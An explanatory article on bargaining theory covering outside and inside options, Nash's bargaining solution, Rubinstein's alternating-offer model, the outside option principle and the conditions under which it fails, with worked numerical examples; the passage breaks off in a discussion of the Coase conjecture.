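# Outside options and the right to leave a cooperative arrangement in bargaining theory and among AI agents

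## What agents fall back on when they do not agree

In bargaining theory, an outside option is the payoff an agent gets by ending a negotiation or a joint arrangement and going elsewhere. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or an AI system that makes offers for its owner. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over how to cooperate. What each player could get without the other affects how that conflict ends, though economists disagree about how much.

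Suppose two agents, A and B, can earn 100 from a joint project. Alone, A could earn 30 and B nothing, so the surplus, or what they gain in total by cooperating instead of working apart, is 70. If A's prospects later improve and it could earn 60 alone, the surplus falls to 40. If B could then also earn 50 alone, there would be no surplus, and the two would do better to part. When there is a surplus, both agents want a deal, but many deals would be acceptable. With A's option at 30, for example, any split of the 100 that gives A at least 30 and B at least nothing leaves both at least as well off as parting.

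### Leaving, waiting and breaking down

"What A gets without B" is ambiguous, as Muthoo's example of a house sale shows. Aruna would sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000, so the surplus is £20,000. If they are equally impatient and nothing else affects the bargaining, they will probably settle on £60,000. The ambiguity appears when Aruna has something to fall back on.

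Perhaps another buyer has made her a fixed offer, which is her outside option. If she takes it, her talks with Mohan end for good.

A seller may enjoy living in her house while she haggles over its price. That enjoyment is her inside option, which is what an agent receives while the parties still disagree but have not parted. It makes her less desperate to sell, which works in her favour. Muthoo (1999) formalises this in *Inside Options*, a chapter of his textbook on bargaining. If the seller gets utility from the house at a rate g and discounts the future at a rate r, she gets g(1 − e^(−rΔ))/r from a disagreement that lasts for a time Δ. Keeping the house for ever is worth g/r to her, so there are gains from trade only if the buyer values it at more than that.

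The negotiation may also end because of an event that neither of them chose. Muthoo supposes that on each day there is a tiny chance that the housing market picks up. Aruna would then sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, Mohan would buy a different house and come out £7,000 ahead, and the two would have no reason to trade. This pair of payoffs is the breakdown point. It leaves a net surplus of £10,000, and if they are equally patient and equally averse to risk, they will probably halve it. Aruna then makes £8,000 and the price is £58,000.

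An outside option differs from a breakdown in that a player has to decide to use it. In *Outside Options*, another chapter of the same textbook, Muthoo calls opting out a strategic decision, since no random event forces the player to do it. Most of the theoretical dispute depends on this distinction.

Marriage has the same structure over a longer period. The spouses' outside options are their payoffs from divorce, and their inside options are their payoffs from staying married on bad terms, with constant arguments and neglected chores. If neither would gain much from divorce, Muthoo expects the inside options to determine who does the housework, with the spouse who suffers less from the quarrelling getting the better deal. If the husband would do well out of a divorce, his outside option determines the split instead, and the wife's inside option has no effect.

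Divorce law adds two more terms. An exit right is a recognised right to withdraw from a joint arrangement. An exit cost is whatever a leaver forfeits or pays by leaving, which depends heavily on whether it can take its own assets. Both differ from an outside option, since a spouse may be free to leave but have nowhere to go, and an employee with an excellent offer may have signed a contract that forbids taking it. Governments can adjust the terms separately. Muthoo suggests that a state worried about both divorce rates and the position of wives might make divorce "somewhat more painful" and greatly improve public child care. This would lower both spouses' outside options but raise the wife's inside option, because she would no longer have to rely on her husband's help with the children.

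### The Nash bargaining solution

The standard formula for dividing a surplus comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational individuals who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's tastes fully. He singled out one outcome, that of no cooperation between them, and measured everyone's gains from there. Later writers call it the disagreement point: the pair of payoffs, d1 and d2, that a bargaining model assigns to the parties if they never agree. If x1 and x2 are the payoffs from an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement that maximises

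(x1 − d1)(x2 − d2),

where neither party gets less than its disagreement payoff. Nash derived this product from four conditions, which economists now call his axioms:

- Efficiency: no other feasible agreement would make both parties better off.
- Symmetry: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Invariance: the agreement does not depend on the units or the zero point of either party's utility scale.
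- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the one they choose.

Maximizing the product does not always give the parties equal gains. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter goods without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's valuations of the items, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60, and no other swap gives a higher one. When the parties can pay each other in money, and each values an extra pound about the same however large its share, both make the same money profit. Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that efficiency and symmetry alone are then enough to give an even split between players with the same utility function.

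We can apply this to the project by treating what A could earn alone as its disagreement payoff. With an option of 30, the solution maximises (x − 30)(100 − x), where x is A's share. The maximum is at x = 65, which gives A its 30 plus half of the remaining 70. With an option of 60, A gets 80, which is 60 plus half of the remaining 40. The prediction that each party gets its outside option plus half of what remains is called split-the-difference.

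The rival prediction is that A gets 50 when its outside option is worth 30, and 60 when the option is worth 60. On this view, the option of 30 makes no difference because A would get 50 without it. The option of 60 is a binding outside option, meaning one worth more than the share its holder would otherwise receive, so B has to match it but need not offer more. Economists call this the outside option principle, or deal-me-out. It rests on a model of how offers and counter-offers proceed.

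| A could earn alone | Surplus | A's share, split-the-difference | A's share, outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 90 |

The two predictions differ most, by 25, when A's option is worth half the project. They nearly coincide when the option is worth almost nothing or almost the whole project, so an experiment with such options could hardly distinguish them.

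Exit costs reduce the value of an outside option. If A's option is 60 and leaving costs A 20, the option is really worth 40. A's share then falls by 10 under both predictions, from 80 to 70 under split-the-difference and from 60 to 50 under the outside option principle. If the exit cost rises to 30, A's share falls again to 65 under split-the-difference, but it stays at 50 under the outside option principle, as it would with any higher exit cost.

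Both predictions are compatible with Nash's formula, but they use different inputs. Nash's example did not raise the issue because Bill and Jack could fail to agree in only one way, with each keeping his own things. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, count three ways: a player may abandon the talks, a random event may interrupt them, or they may go on forever without result. They note that models of wage negotiations commonly took the payoffs from abandoning the talks as the disagreement point. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call that treatment naive, and Binmore (1991), in a review of Osborne and Rubinstein's *Bargaining and Markets*, judges it "seldom appropriate". Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, had already shown that two models of alternating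 offers lead to Nash's solution, provided the modeller chooses the proper disagreement point.

Binmore had a hand in all four works, so their agreement may not reflect a wider consensus. He and his co-authors also admit to being worried that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, though using a bargaining model that was not strictly comparable.

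### Empty threats and the price of delay

An offer from elsewhere may not strengthen a person's bargaining position if accepting it would leave them worse off. Muthoo imagines an employee who asks for a rise because another firm has offered £65,000. The employer already pays the employee £65,001, so it can ignore the threat to quit.

Game theorists make this precise with the idea of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Such an equilibrium can depend on a bluff. Suppose A, which can get 30 by leaving, vows to leave unless it gets 65. If B believes the vow, B does best to agree, and A never has to carry it out. Neither gains by acting differently, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if B refused and A could still get 50 by staying, A would not leave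 for 30. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out A's vow because it requires every player to act in its own interest at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

Muthoo applies this reasoning to a thief, Jake, who has stolen a million dollars and is bargaining over a bribe with the corrupt policeman who caught him. If the policeman reports Jake, Jake loses the money and pays a penalty, and the policeman gets nothing. Muthoo concludes that the bribe will be half a million dollars, however severe the penalty, because the policeman would always rather have the bribe than nothing. Under split-the-difference, the penalty does matter. If it were equivalent to a fine of $600,000, Jake would have $1.6 million at stake in staying unreported, and the bribe would be $800,000. The two answers differ only because the policeman has no reason of his own to report a thief who will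 not pay. If he would do so out of anger, his threat would be credible.

If A will not leave, though, something else has to push the two towards a deal, and in most of these models it is time. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a payoff one round later is worth now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a share of 50 in the next round is worth 45 today, and a share of 50 two rounds away is worth 40.5. An agent with a higher discount factor is more patient and gets a better deal. In Muthoo's house sale, Mohan might pay Aruna £69,000 if he desperately needs somewhere to live and she is in no hurry.

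An agent can also fall back on delay. If it refuses an offer and keeps bargaining, it gets its inside option, if it has one, and a later, less valuable deal. Supporters of the outside option principle hold that the parties compare offers with this outcome, as long as neither would actually leave.

### BATNA

Outside economics, most people learn these ideas through BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced the term in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981). A negotiator lists what it could do if the talks fail, works out the value of each option and picks the best. A deal is then worth accepting only if it is at least as good as that option. In the project, A's BATNA is at first the job that pays 30, so A should turn down anything less than 30.

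The term BATNA is looser than economists' terms. People often explain it as the best outside option, independent of the other side, but Sebenius, in *BATNAs in Negotiation* (2017), lists this among the common descriptions that can mislead. He adds that readers of early accounts could wrongly conclude that a BATNA cannot itself be a negotiated agreement. Aruna's BATNA might well be a deal she has yet to strike with another buyer. A union's may be a strike, whose value depends on how long the employer holds out. A strike is closer to an inside option because the two sides have not parted.

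Some accounts also equate a BATNA with the disagreement point in Nash's theory, without noting that this is disputed. Everyone agrees that A will refuse less than 30 if A's BATNA is 30. Treating the BATNA as the disagreement point also implies that it raises A's share from 50 to 65, and negotiators who regard every improvement in their alternatives as leverage rely on this further claim.

Two questions need evidence. The first is whether an unused fallback changes the division. If it does, A should work to raise its option from 10 to 30 even if it never means to leave, and B should work to lower it. If it doesn't, both are wasting their effort until A's option comes near 50.

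The other question is whether a right to leave helps cooperation last. A partner who can leave does not have to put up with exploitation, and may be more willing to join in the first place. But they may also leave as soon as something better turns up, and the other partner, foreseeing this, may put less into the project from the start.

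## How a fallback enters the division: models of alternating offers

Nash's formula leaves out how the parties reach agreement, so we cannot tell from it which fallback to use. In the 1980s economists began to model the bargaining itself. They specified who may make an offer, who may respond and who may leave, then worked out what self-interested players would do. They usually started from a model by Ariel Rubinstein.

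### Rubinstein's model

In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players divide a pie of size 1. One player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. There is no last round, and if the players never agree, both get nothing. Each player knows everything relevant about the other, and a refused offer binds neither of them.

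In shorter versions of the game, the division depends heavily on the order of moves and on how much delay reduces the payoffs. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a lecture at the University of Toronto, starts with a single offer. Suppose B proposes how to divide the 100 from the joint project, and both get nothing if A refuses. A will accept anything, so B keeps the whole 100. If A may make one counter-offer and delay doesn't reduce the payoffs, A can refuse B's offer and then demand the whole 100. If every payoff instead loses a tenth of its value each round, the 100 that A can get in the second round is worth only 90 in the first. B therefore offers 90 at once, A accepts, and B keeps 10.

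When there is no last round, the players cannot reason backwards from one. But the game looks the same every time a given player is about to propose, so it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which each player always makes the same proposal and accepts any offer at least as good as what it would get by refusing.

Let d be the discount factor of both players, and let p be the share that a proposer gets. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets p then, which is worth dp now. The responder will turn down anything less than dp, and the proposer has no reason to offer more. The proposer therefore keeps

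p = 1 − dp,

so p = 1/(1 + d), and the responder gets the rest, d/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 of the 100 and the responder 47.4. If the responder refused, it would get 52.6 a round later, which is worth 47.4 today, so it may as well accept. The players agree in the first round and waste nothing on delay.

This shows that the division is an equilibrium, but there might be others. Rubinstein proved that there are none, and Shaked and Sutton (1984), in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, found a shorter proof. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the least. A responder cannot expect more than dM from refusing, so the proposer can be sure of at least 1 − dM. A responder will not settle for less than dm either, so the proposer cannot get more than 1 − dm. In symbols,

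m ≥ 1 − dM and M ≤ 1 − dm.

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives M ≤ 1/(1 + d), and substituting the second into the first gives m ≥ 1/(1 + d). Since m cannot be larger than M, both must equal 1/(1 + d).

If the players have different discount factors, d₁ for the first proposer and d₂ for the other, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). Suppose B proposes first with a discount factor of 0.95, and A's is 0.8. Then B gets 83.3% and A gets 16.7%, although neither has an outside option.

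Going first is also an advantage, but usually a small one. It is worth about 5 units when both discount factors are 0.9 and half a unit when they are 0.99. As d approaches 1, the division approaches 50–50. A discount factor close to 1 can mean that the players are very patient or that the rounds are very short, and Binmore and colleagues prefer the second interpretation in their 1989 survey. One objection to the model is that a player who has just refused an offer has no obvious reason to wait long before making a counteroffer, but this objection is much weaker if the wait is negligible.

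The result depends on some details of the model. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both have discount factors above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium outcome. They think it is usually more realistic to treat money as finely divisible. Any division is also possible when three players must all agree and are not too impatient. The form of the delay cost matters too. Rubinstein also considered players who each lose a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage. The player with the lower cost then gets the whole pie if it proposes first, and the whole pie minus its own cost for one round if it does not, however small the difference between the two costs.

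### Adding a right to quit

Players in Rubinstein's model cannot leave. Shaked and Sutton let one side do so. In their model, a firm bargains with a worker but may switch, subject to certain frictions, to an unemployed rival. They wanted to capture the difference in position between employed "insiders" and unemployed "outsiders". In *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (1986), Sutton then used one party's outside option as his main illustration of what the new models could add to Nash's theory.

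Suppose that B makes the first offer. After hearing an offer from B, A can accept it, refuse it and make a counter-offer, or quit for a payoff of w.

If w = 30 and d = 0.9, quitting is worth 30 to A, while refusing and making a counter-offer is worth 47.4, as before. A will therefore never quit, so B can keep offering 47.4 and ignore any threat to leave. The same comparison holds in every later round, so the right to quit does not improve A's prospects. For any w below d/(1 + d) of the total, the equilibrium is the one Rubinstein found.

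If w is 60, A would rather leave than take 47.4, so B offers exactly 60 and keeps 40. If A refused and asked for more, B would accept 36 in the next round, because it expects to get 40 in the round after that and 0.9 × 40 = 36. A could then keep 64, but 64 a round later is worth only 57.6 today. A therefore accepts the 60, and B does not need to offer more.

The general argument has the same steps. B offers w and keeps 1 − w. When it is A's turn to propose, B accepts d(1 − w), which leaves A with 1 − d(1 − w). A prefers w now to that share a round later if

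w ≥ d[1 − d(1 − w)],

which simplifies to w ≥ d/(1 + d). So the threshold at which A's option starts to matter is exactly the share that A would get without it. With d = 0.9 the threshold is 47.4. As the players become very patient it rises to 50, which yields the outside option principle's shares of 50 and 60 for options of 30 and 60. The option acts only as a floor under A's share.

However, if A makes the first offer, it gets 64 with an outside option of 60, because B would lose by waiting. The extra 4 is the usual advantage of going first, and it shrinks to zero as d approaches 1.

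The threshold depends on how patient the two sides are. It is near 50 when they are equally patient, but in the example where A's discount factor is 0.8 and B's is 0.95, A gets only 16.7 without an option. An option of 30 therefore binds and nearly doubles A's share. Muthoo observes that people who have been out of work for a long time may accept a job at almost any wage. Even a modest alternative would help them, though not an applicant who could easily wait.

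All of this assumes that A can leave only after hearing an offer from B, so B always has a last chance to keep A from leaving. If A could also leave right after B rejects A's offer, the game could have several equilibria.

### When chance can end the talks

Players may settle because they are impatient or because they fear that talks will collapse. Binmore and colleagues compared these two motives in their 1986 article. In their model of the second, the players do not mind waiting, but after every refusal an outside event may end the negotiation, in which case each player gets its breakdown payoff.

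Suppose the chance is one in ten, and a breakdown gives A 30 and B nothing. Let x be A's share when B proposes, and y its share when A proposes. If A refuses B's offer, it gets y with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.1. If B refuses A's offer, it gets 100 − x with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other accept, so

x = 0.9y + 3 and 100 − y = 0.9(100 − x).

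The solution is x = 63.2 and y = 66.8. The two numbers get closer together as the chance of a breakdown falls, and both approach 65 as it approaches zero. With a breakdown payoff of 60, they approach 80. So in this limit the players again split the difference, provided that neither is averse to risk.

In both models A would rather have a deal than 30. But A can ignore an outside option of 30 by not taking it, whereas a breakdown can leave A with 30 against its will. The breakdown payoff is therefore part of what A can expect if it refuses an offer. Suppose a breakdown gave A 40 instead. A refusal would have a one in ten chance of bringing A the extra 10, which directly adds 1 to the value of refusing. A would then hold out for a better offer from B, which lowers what B can expect from refusing A's offers, so A can demand more when it proposes. This in turn makes A's refusals worth still more.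 Together, these effects raise A's share when B proposes by 5.3.

A tiny risk of breakdown can move A's share from 50 to 65 because nothing else in this model pushes the players to agree. The division therefore depends on how much each player would lose in a breakdown, not on how probable a breakdown is. At a 50–50 split, A would lose 20 and B would lose 50, so A could hold out for more. At 65–35, each would lose 35.

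Most real negotiators face both pressures. For this case Binmore and colleagues give a formula in their survey. If breakdowns occur at a rate λ and a player discounts the future at a rate ρ, the disagreement payoff to enter for that player is its breakdown payoff multiplied by

λ/(λ + ρ).

When the discount rate equals the risk of breakdown, A's 30 counts as 15, and A gets 57.5. If the discount rate is 9% a year and the risk of breakdown is 1% a year, the 30 counts as only 3, and A gets 51.5. A breakdown payoff may therefore count fully, partly or hardly at all, which makes the two predictions look less like opposites.

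They also suggest that critics underrate split-the-difference. Money loses very little value over a negotiation of a few weeks. If A and B discounted at 5% a year but faced a 1% risk each week that the deal would fall through, the 30 would count as about 27, and A would get about 64. This calculation assumes that waiting costs them nothing apart from discounting, which is not true of a firm whose factory stands idle.

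A right to quit still acts as a floor when added to this mixed model. If the discount rate and the breakdown rate are equal and A would get 30 after a breakdown, A gets 57.5 whether quitting would give it 40 or 55. If quitting would give it 60, A gets 60.

### What the parties receive while they disagree

An inside option also behaves like a disagreement point. Suppose there is no risk of breakdown, but A earns 3 in every round that passes without a deal. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 3 every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If A refuses an offer, it gets 3 now and y a round later, so again x = 0.9y + 3. B gets nothing from a round of disagreement and discounts the next round by a tenth, so its equation is also the same as with a one-in-ten risk of breakdown. The shares are therefore the same too.

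This table compares A's share when B makes the first offer. "Costly delay" means a discount factor of 0.9 or, where talks can break down, a one-in-ten risk of breakdown after each refusal.

| How A would get its fallback | Worth 30, costly delay | Worth 30, negligible cost of delay | Worth 60, costly delay | Worth 60, negligible cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By quitting after an offer | 47.4 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
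| Through a chance breakdown | 63.2 | 65 | 78.9 | 80 |
| As income while the talks last | 63.2 | 65 | 78.9 | 80 |

Binmore and colleagues recommend using the income each side receives during a strike as the status quo in a wage negotiation. What strikers could earn in a permanent job elsewhere is a separate matter. Muthoo concludes that a union should build up its strike fund before the talks begin, and a firm its stock of finished goods. His example is Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, who had the Coal Board build up a year's supply of coal to defeat the miners' union. These reserves make it easier to hold out in a dispute, but they don't improve what either side could get by leaving.

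An inside option sometimes depends on how the parties behave while they disagree, so treating it as a fixed number can be too simple. Employees without a new contract, for example, may strike, work slowly or carry on as usual, and the employer can respond in several ways. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' actions determine what they receive in each round of disagreement, and show that the bargaining can then have more than one equilibrium. Before entering an inside option in Nash's formula, an economist would need to explain why the parties will behave one way rather than another during the disagreement.

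### Which fallback belongs in Nash's formula

The models suggest that how a fallback enters the division should depend on how the agent would come to receive it. If it would arrive by chance or while the talks continue, it belongs in the formula. If the agent can get it only by choosing to end the talks, it should be a floor on the agent's share.

By this test, economists who put alternatives into the formula are often right. Muthoo gives the example of two firms dividing the returns from a new technology when an outside firm discovers a better one. Neither firm chose that event, and what each would be left with affects how eager it is to settle. He also treats it as random when negotiators get fed up and walk out. This greatly widens the case for split-the-difference, because an agent that would never leave by calculation might still leave in anger. If B thinks there is a real chance of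 this, A's alternative affects the division even when it is worth less than B's offer. But an economist who relies on such a risk should state it and defend its size, since otherwise they are assuming what is in dispute.

The formula may also suit the questions of what a just agreement would be and how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute, which Binmore and colleagues expressly set aside. An arbiter might think it fair for both parties to gain equally over what they could get apart, and could then split the difference without assuming that either would leave.

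It is a mistake to let an alternative affect the division if nobody would choose it and no accident would bring it about. Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, argue that this applies to a job-seeker who has found a suitable employer. Both gain from the match, so neither can credibly threaten to end the talks and send the job-seeker back to searching. They can only threaten to hold out, so the wage depends on how much each would lose from delay, and unemployment has limited influence on it. If the employer might cancel the vacancy during the talks, however, the job-seeker could end up unemployed without choosing to, and the state of the labour market would matter more.

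Legal scholars have had a similar argument about injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison argued in 1999 that a plaintiff might seek an injunction it did not really want, hoping to sell it back to the defendant at a high price. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, replied that the price depends on whether the parties can still bargain once the defendant has begun to obey.

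One example in the debate is a stylised version of an Oklahoma case. A miner has promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land. The work would cost the miner $30,000 but is worth only $8,000 to the farmer. A court could order the miner to do it or award the farmer $10,000 in damages. If the court orders the work, the miner will want to pay the farmer to waive it. Ayres and Madison used Nash's formula, which gives the farmer $19,000. This is the $8,000 the work is worth to the farmer plus half of the $22,000 that the two save by leaving the soil alone.

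Wickelgren puts the payment at $8,000. Once the miner restores the soil, there is nothing left to bargain over, so insisting on the work is an outside option. If the miner offers $8,000, the farmer gains nothing by insisting, so the miner need not raise the offer. A farmer who values the work at $8,000 would do better to ask for the damages. Wickelgren reasons that a farmer who asks for the order instead most likely values the restored land at more than $10,000.

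A continuing duty is different. Suppose a mine has to deliver coal every month, and each delivery brings the buyer a gain of 2 and costs the mine 10 more than the contract price. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, all future deliveries are worth 20 to the buyer and cost the mine a net 100. The deliveries continue while the parties negotiate, so these are inside options and Nash's formula applies. The mine pays 60 to end the contract. It could instead break the contract and pay damages of 80, but this outside option has no effect because the negotiated price is lower. Wickelgren accepts that a plaintiff can use an order to perform such a duty as leverage.

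Wickelgren's answer in the topsoil case depends on his assumptions about what the miner knows and when the farmer can act. A miner who was unsure how much the farmer valued the work might offer more than $8,000 to reduce the risk of a refusal. The answer also assumes that the miner has time to make one more offer before the farmer can enforce the order. Wickelgren thinks this is realistic in almost all legal disputes, because courts do not act instantly and the miner can always call back with another offer. He concedes that it may not hold when people trade by telephone or computer and can close a deal with someone else as soon as an offer fails.

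## Conditions under which the outside option principle fails

The models behind the outside option principle assume that B can always improve its offer before A leaves, that A's option has a fixed value, and that both players know everything relevant about each other. Economists have since relaxed each of these assumptions and found that the principle can then fail.

### Leaving after one's own offer is refused

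The outside option principle can fail when A can leave only right after B refuses A's offer, because this timing can turn the offer into an ultimatum. If B believes that A will leave after a refusal, B will accept even an offer that leaves B almost nothing. Shaked analysed this case in 1994, and *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) reviews it alongside related models.

Whether A would really leave depends on what it expects from staying. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and A's outside option is worth 60. If B refuses A's offer, A can take the 60 or wait for B's offer in the next round. An offer of 66.7 one round later is worth 60 today, so A leaves if it expects less than 66.7 and stays if it expects more. Either expectation can be part of an equilibrium, and A's threat to leave is stronger when it expects less from staying. When B makes the first offer, A's share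 can therefore be anything from 66.7 to 90, whereas with the original timing A got exactly 60. The 90 is today's value of taking the whole 100 by ultimatum in the next round.

In this model, an outside option worth less than 42.6 to A still makes no difference, and A gets the same 47.4 as in Rubinstein's game. As the players become very patient, this threshold rises to 50, and an option above it can bring A any share from the option's own value up to the whole project. So the principle still holds for options that are not binding, but a binding option may bring its holder far more than its value.

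The same reasoning applies to a worker with a job offer from another firm. According to *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation*, if the worker expects the employer only to match that offer next time, the worker can credibly threaten to quit if the employer refuses a demand. The worker can then demand the entire net surplus.

The other half of the principle fails when both players can leave after any refusal. *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options* (Ponsatí and Sákovics, 1998) shows that this creates a continuum of equilibria even if leaving is worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer can get anything from 10 to 100 percent of the surplus, whereas in Rubinstein's game it gets 52.6 percent. A player whose offer is refused becomes the responder in the next round. If it expects to get nothing then, it loses nothing by leaving now, so its offer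 can serve as an ultimatum. That expectation can be correct because the other player can make the same kind of ultimatum in the next round.

When the outside options are worthless, the argument requires a player to leave even though it is indifferent. This indifference disappears once the options are worth something, because a payoff now is better than the same payoff a round later. Suppose A's option is worth 30, B's is worth zero and B makes the first offer. A's equilibrium share can then be anything from 30 to 90. At the lower end, A gets less than the 47.4 it would get if neither player could leave, because B can also issue ultimatums. In some equilibria, the players also take a long time to agree.

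Outside options of intermediate value can produce a continuum of equilibria even when players are not always free to leave after a refusal. *Randomly available outside options in bargaining* (Ponsati and Sákovics, 2001) shows this in a model where chance determines whether a player can leave.

Cunyat's survey attributes the failure of the outside option principle to the proposer's right to quit. If players can leave only when responding to an offer, there is a single equilibrium and the principle holds, even when both players have outside options. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, tested this contrast in the laboratory, calling the responder-only case a bazaar and the case in which proposers can quit a high-tech market.

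An option's value may also change during the talks. Cunyat reports a 1994 model by Rubio in which only a responder can quit and the payoff from quitting varies from round to round. Suppose B makes offers in rounds 1 and 3, A makes one in round 2, and quitting is worth 80 to A in round 3 but nothing at any other time. In round 3, B would have to offer 80 and would keep 20. In round 2, B would therefore accept 18, leaving A with 82. In round 1, B has to offer the present value of that 82, which is 73.8. They settle in round 1, when A's option is worthless, but the option still raises A's share by more than 26. The principle holds here only if we apply it to A's later options as well as its current one.

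### When the option is another negotiation

The simplest outside option is a fixed offer from a second buyer. Often, though, the seller has no fixed offer, only a second person to bargain with, and what that person will pay depends on how the bargaining goes. Abreu and Manea (2025) study this case in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*. A seller has one item, which is worth nothing to her. One buyer values it at h and the other at a lower value l, and all three know these values. In each round the seller chooses a buyer to approach, and a coin toss decides whether she or that buyer names a price. If the other refuses, the seller chooses again in the next round.

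The principle predicts that the high-value buyer gets the item at a price of

max(h/2, l)

when the players are very patient. With h = 100 and l = 60, the price is 60. If l were 40, the price would be 50, the same as if the low-value buyer did not exist. Split-the-difference, with l as the disagreement payoff, would give 80 and 70.

Abreu and Manea confirm that the price follows the outside option principle when players use Markov strategies, which ignore everything that happened in earlier rounds. The seller then rarely approaches the low buyer, who knows that he will probably lose the item if he refuses. He would therefore pay nearly 60 for it, and the high buyer has to match that.

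If players can also respond to what happened earlier, the seller can end up with any price from h/2 to h, which is 50 to 100 in the example. The item may also go to the low buyer, or the sale may come only after a costly delay. The price range is the same when l is 40, so a non-binding option can raise the price, which the principle rules out.

Prices below 60 occur when the seller is too loyal. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and everyone expects the seller to return to the buyer she last approached. In the lowest-price equilibrium, she returns to the high buyer with certainty and to the low buyer with probability 96%, so neither buyer has much reason to fear losing the item to the other. The low buyer will pay no more than 50.5, although the item is worth 60 to him, because he expects another chance if he refuses. The seller gains nothing by switching because her expected payoff is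 50 with either buyer.

Prices above 60 rest on a threat of delay. If the high buyer refuses the seller's offer, she spends T rounds in fruitless talks with the low buyer before she comes back. If she refuses the high buyer's offer, they simply try again in the next round. With T = 3, a refusal costs the high buyer four rounds and the seller one, and when both are very patient they divide the 100 in the ratio of four to one, at a price of 80. In general the price approaches

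h(T + 1)/(T + 2),

so a longer threatened delay brings it closer to 100. The seller has a reason to carry out the threat because everyone expects the price to drop to 60 if she returns early.

Abreu and Manea then look for the mildest restrictions on behaviour that would bring the principle back, and propose two:

- A refusal does not dramatically raise the refusing buyer's chance of trading relative to the other buyer's. Formally, the ratio of the two chances, discounted for delay, may not grow by more than some fixed factor M, which can be large.
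- The seller never approaches a buyer hoping that the talks will fail. Her payoff may improve after a failure, but not by enough to make up for the lost round.

The restriction on refusals rules out the over-loyal seller. In the example, if she turns from the low buyer to the high buyer, the high buyer's refusal raises his chance of getting the item from 4% to 100%. This restriction alone guarantees a price of at least max(h/2, l) in the limit. The restriction on hoping for failure rules out the threat of delay, in which the seller's prospects improve with every failed meeting. Together the two restrictions imply the principle's price, and neither is enough alone when l is above h/2.

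Both restrictions seem reasonable for most sales. The threat of delay is especially hard to believe, because skipping the fruitless meetings would make the seller and the high buyer better off and leave the low buyer no worse off. But over-loyalty describes some real relationships well. A firm that always goes back to its usual supplier after a quarrel gives that supplier little reason to improve its terms, however many rivals it has. Abreu and Manea suggest that economists judge both restrictions case by case.

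The range of prices is narrower when the seller meets a buyer at random in each round, with equal probability, because she cannot avoid the high buyer for long. When l is below h/2, this removes the threat of delay, and the price for very patient players is always h/2. When l is between h/2 and h, prices can still come close to h, but they cannot fall below h/4 + l/2, which is 55 in the example. The lowest price for which Abreu and Manea construct an equilibrium is about 58, and they conjecture that no lower price is possible.

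| Low buyer's value, with the high buyer's at 100 | Principle's price | Possible prices, seller chooses whom to approach | Possible prices, random matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 50 to 100 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 to 100 | from about 58 (certainly no lower than 55) to 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 to 100 | 100 |

An odd consequence is that the seller can be worse off when one buyer values the item more. If both buyers value it at 60 and matching is random, she gets 60 in every equilibrium. If one buyer's value rises to 100, she gets only 58 in at least one equilibrium. To restore the principle under random matching, Abreu and Manea require that neither party has better prospects after a failed negotiation than before it, and that meeting the wrong buyer delays the seller by at most one round.

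The order of offers also matters here. In a model by Chatterjee, Dutta, Ray and Sengupta (1993), a buyer who refuses an offer makes the next one himself, so he can hold up a sale to his rival. Abreu and Manea point out that once the seller has approached the high buyer, she cannot expect more than h/2, even if a rival would pay 60.

### When the buyer's value and option are private

Sellers rarely know exactly what a buyer would pay, and economists usually begin analyzing this problem with the Coase conjecture, which Ronald Coase proposed in 1972. Suppose a seller makes all the offers to a buyer who values an item at 100 with a probability of 60% and at 60 otherwise. The seller would like to charge 100 and stick to it. But if the buyer refuses, the seller will conclude that the value is probably 60 and cut the price. A buyer who foresees this will not pay much more than 60, even if the item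 is worth 100 to him. The conjecture is that the price falls to about 60 almost at once when the seller can change it very often.

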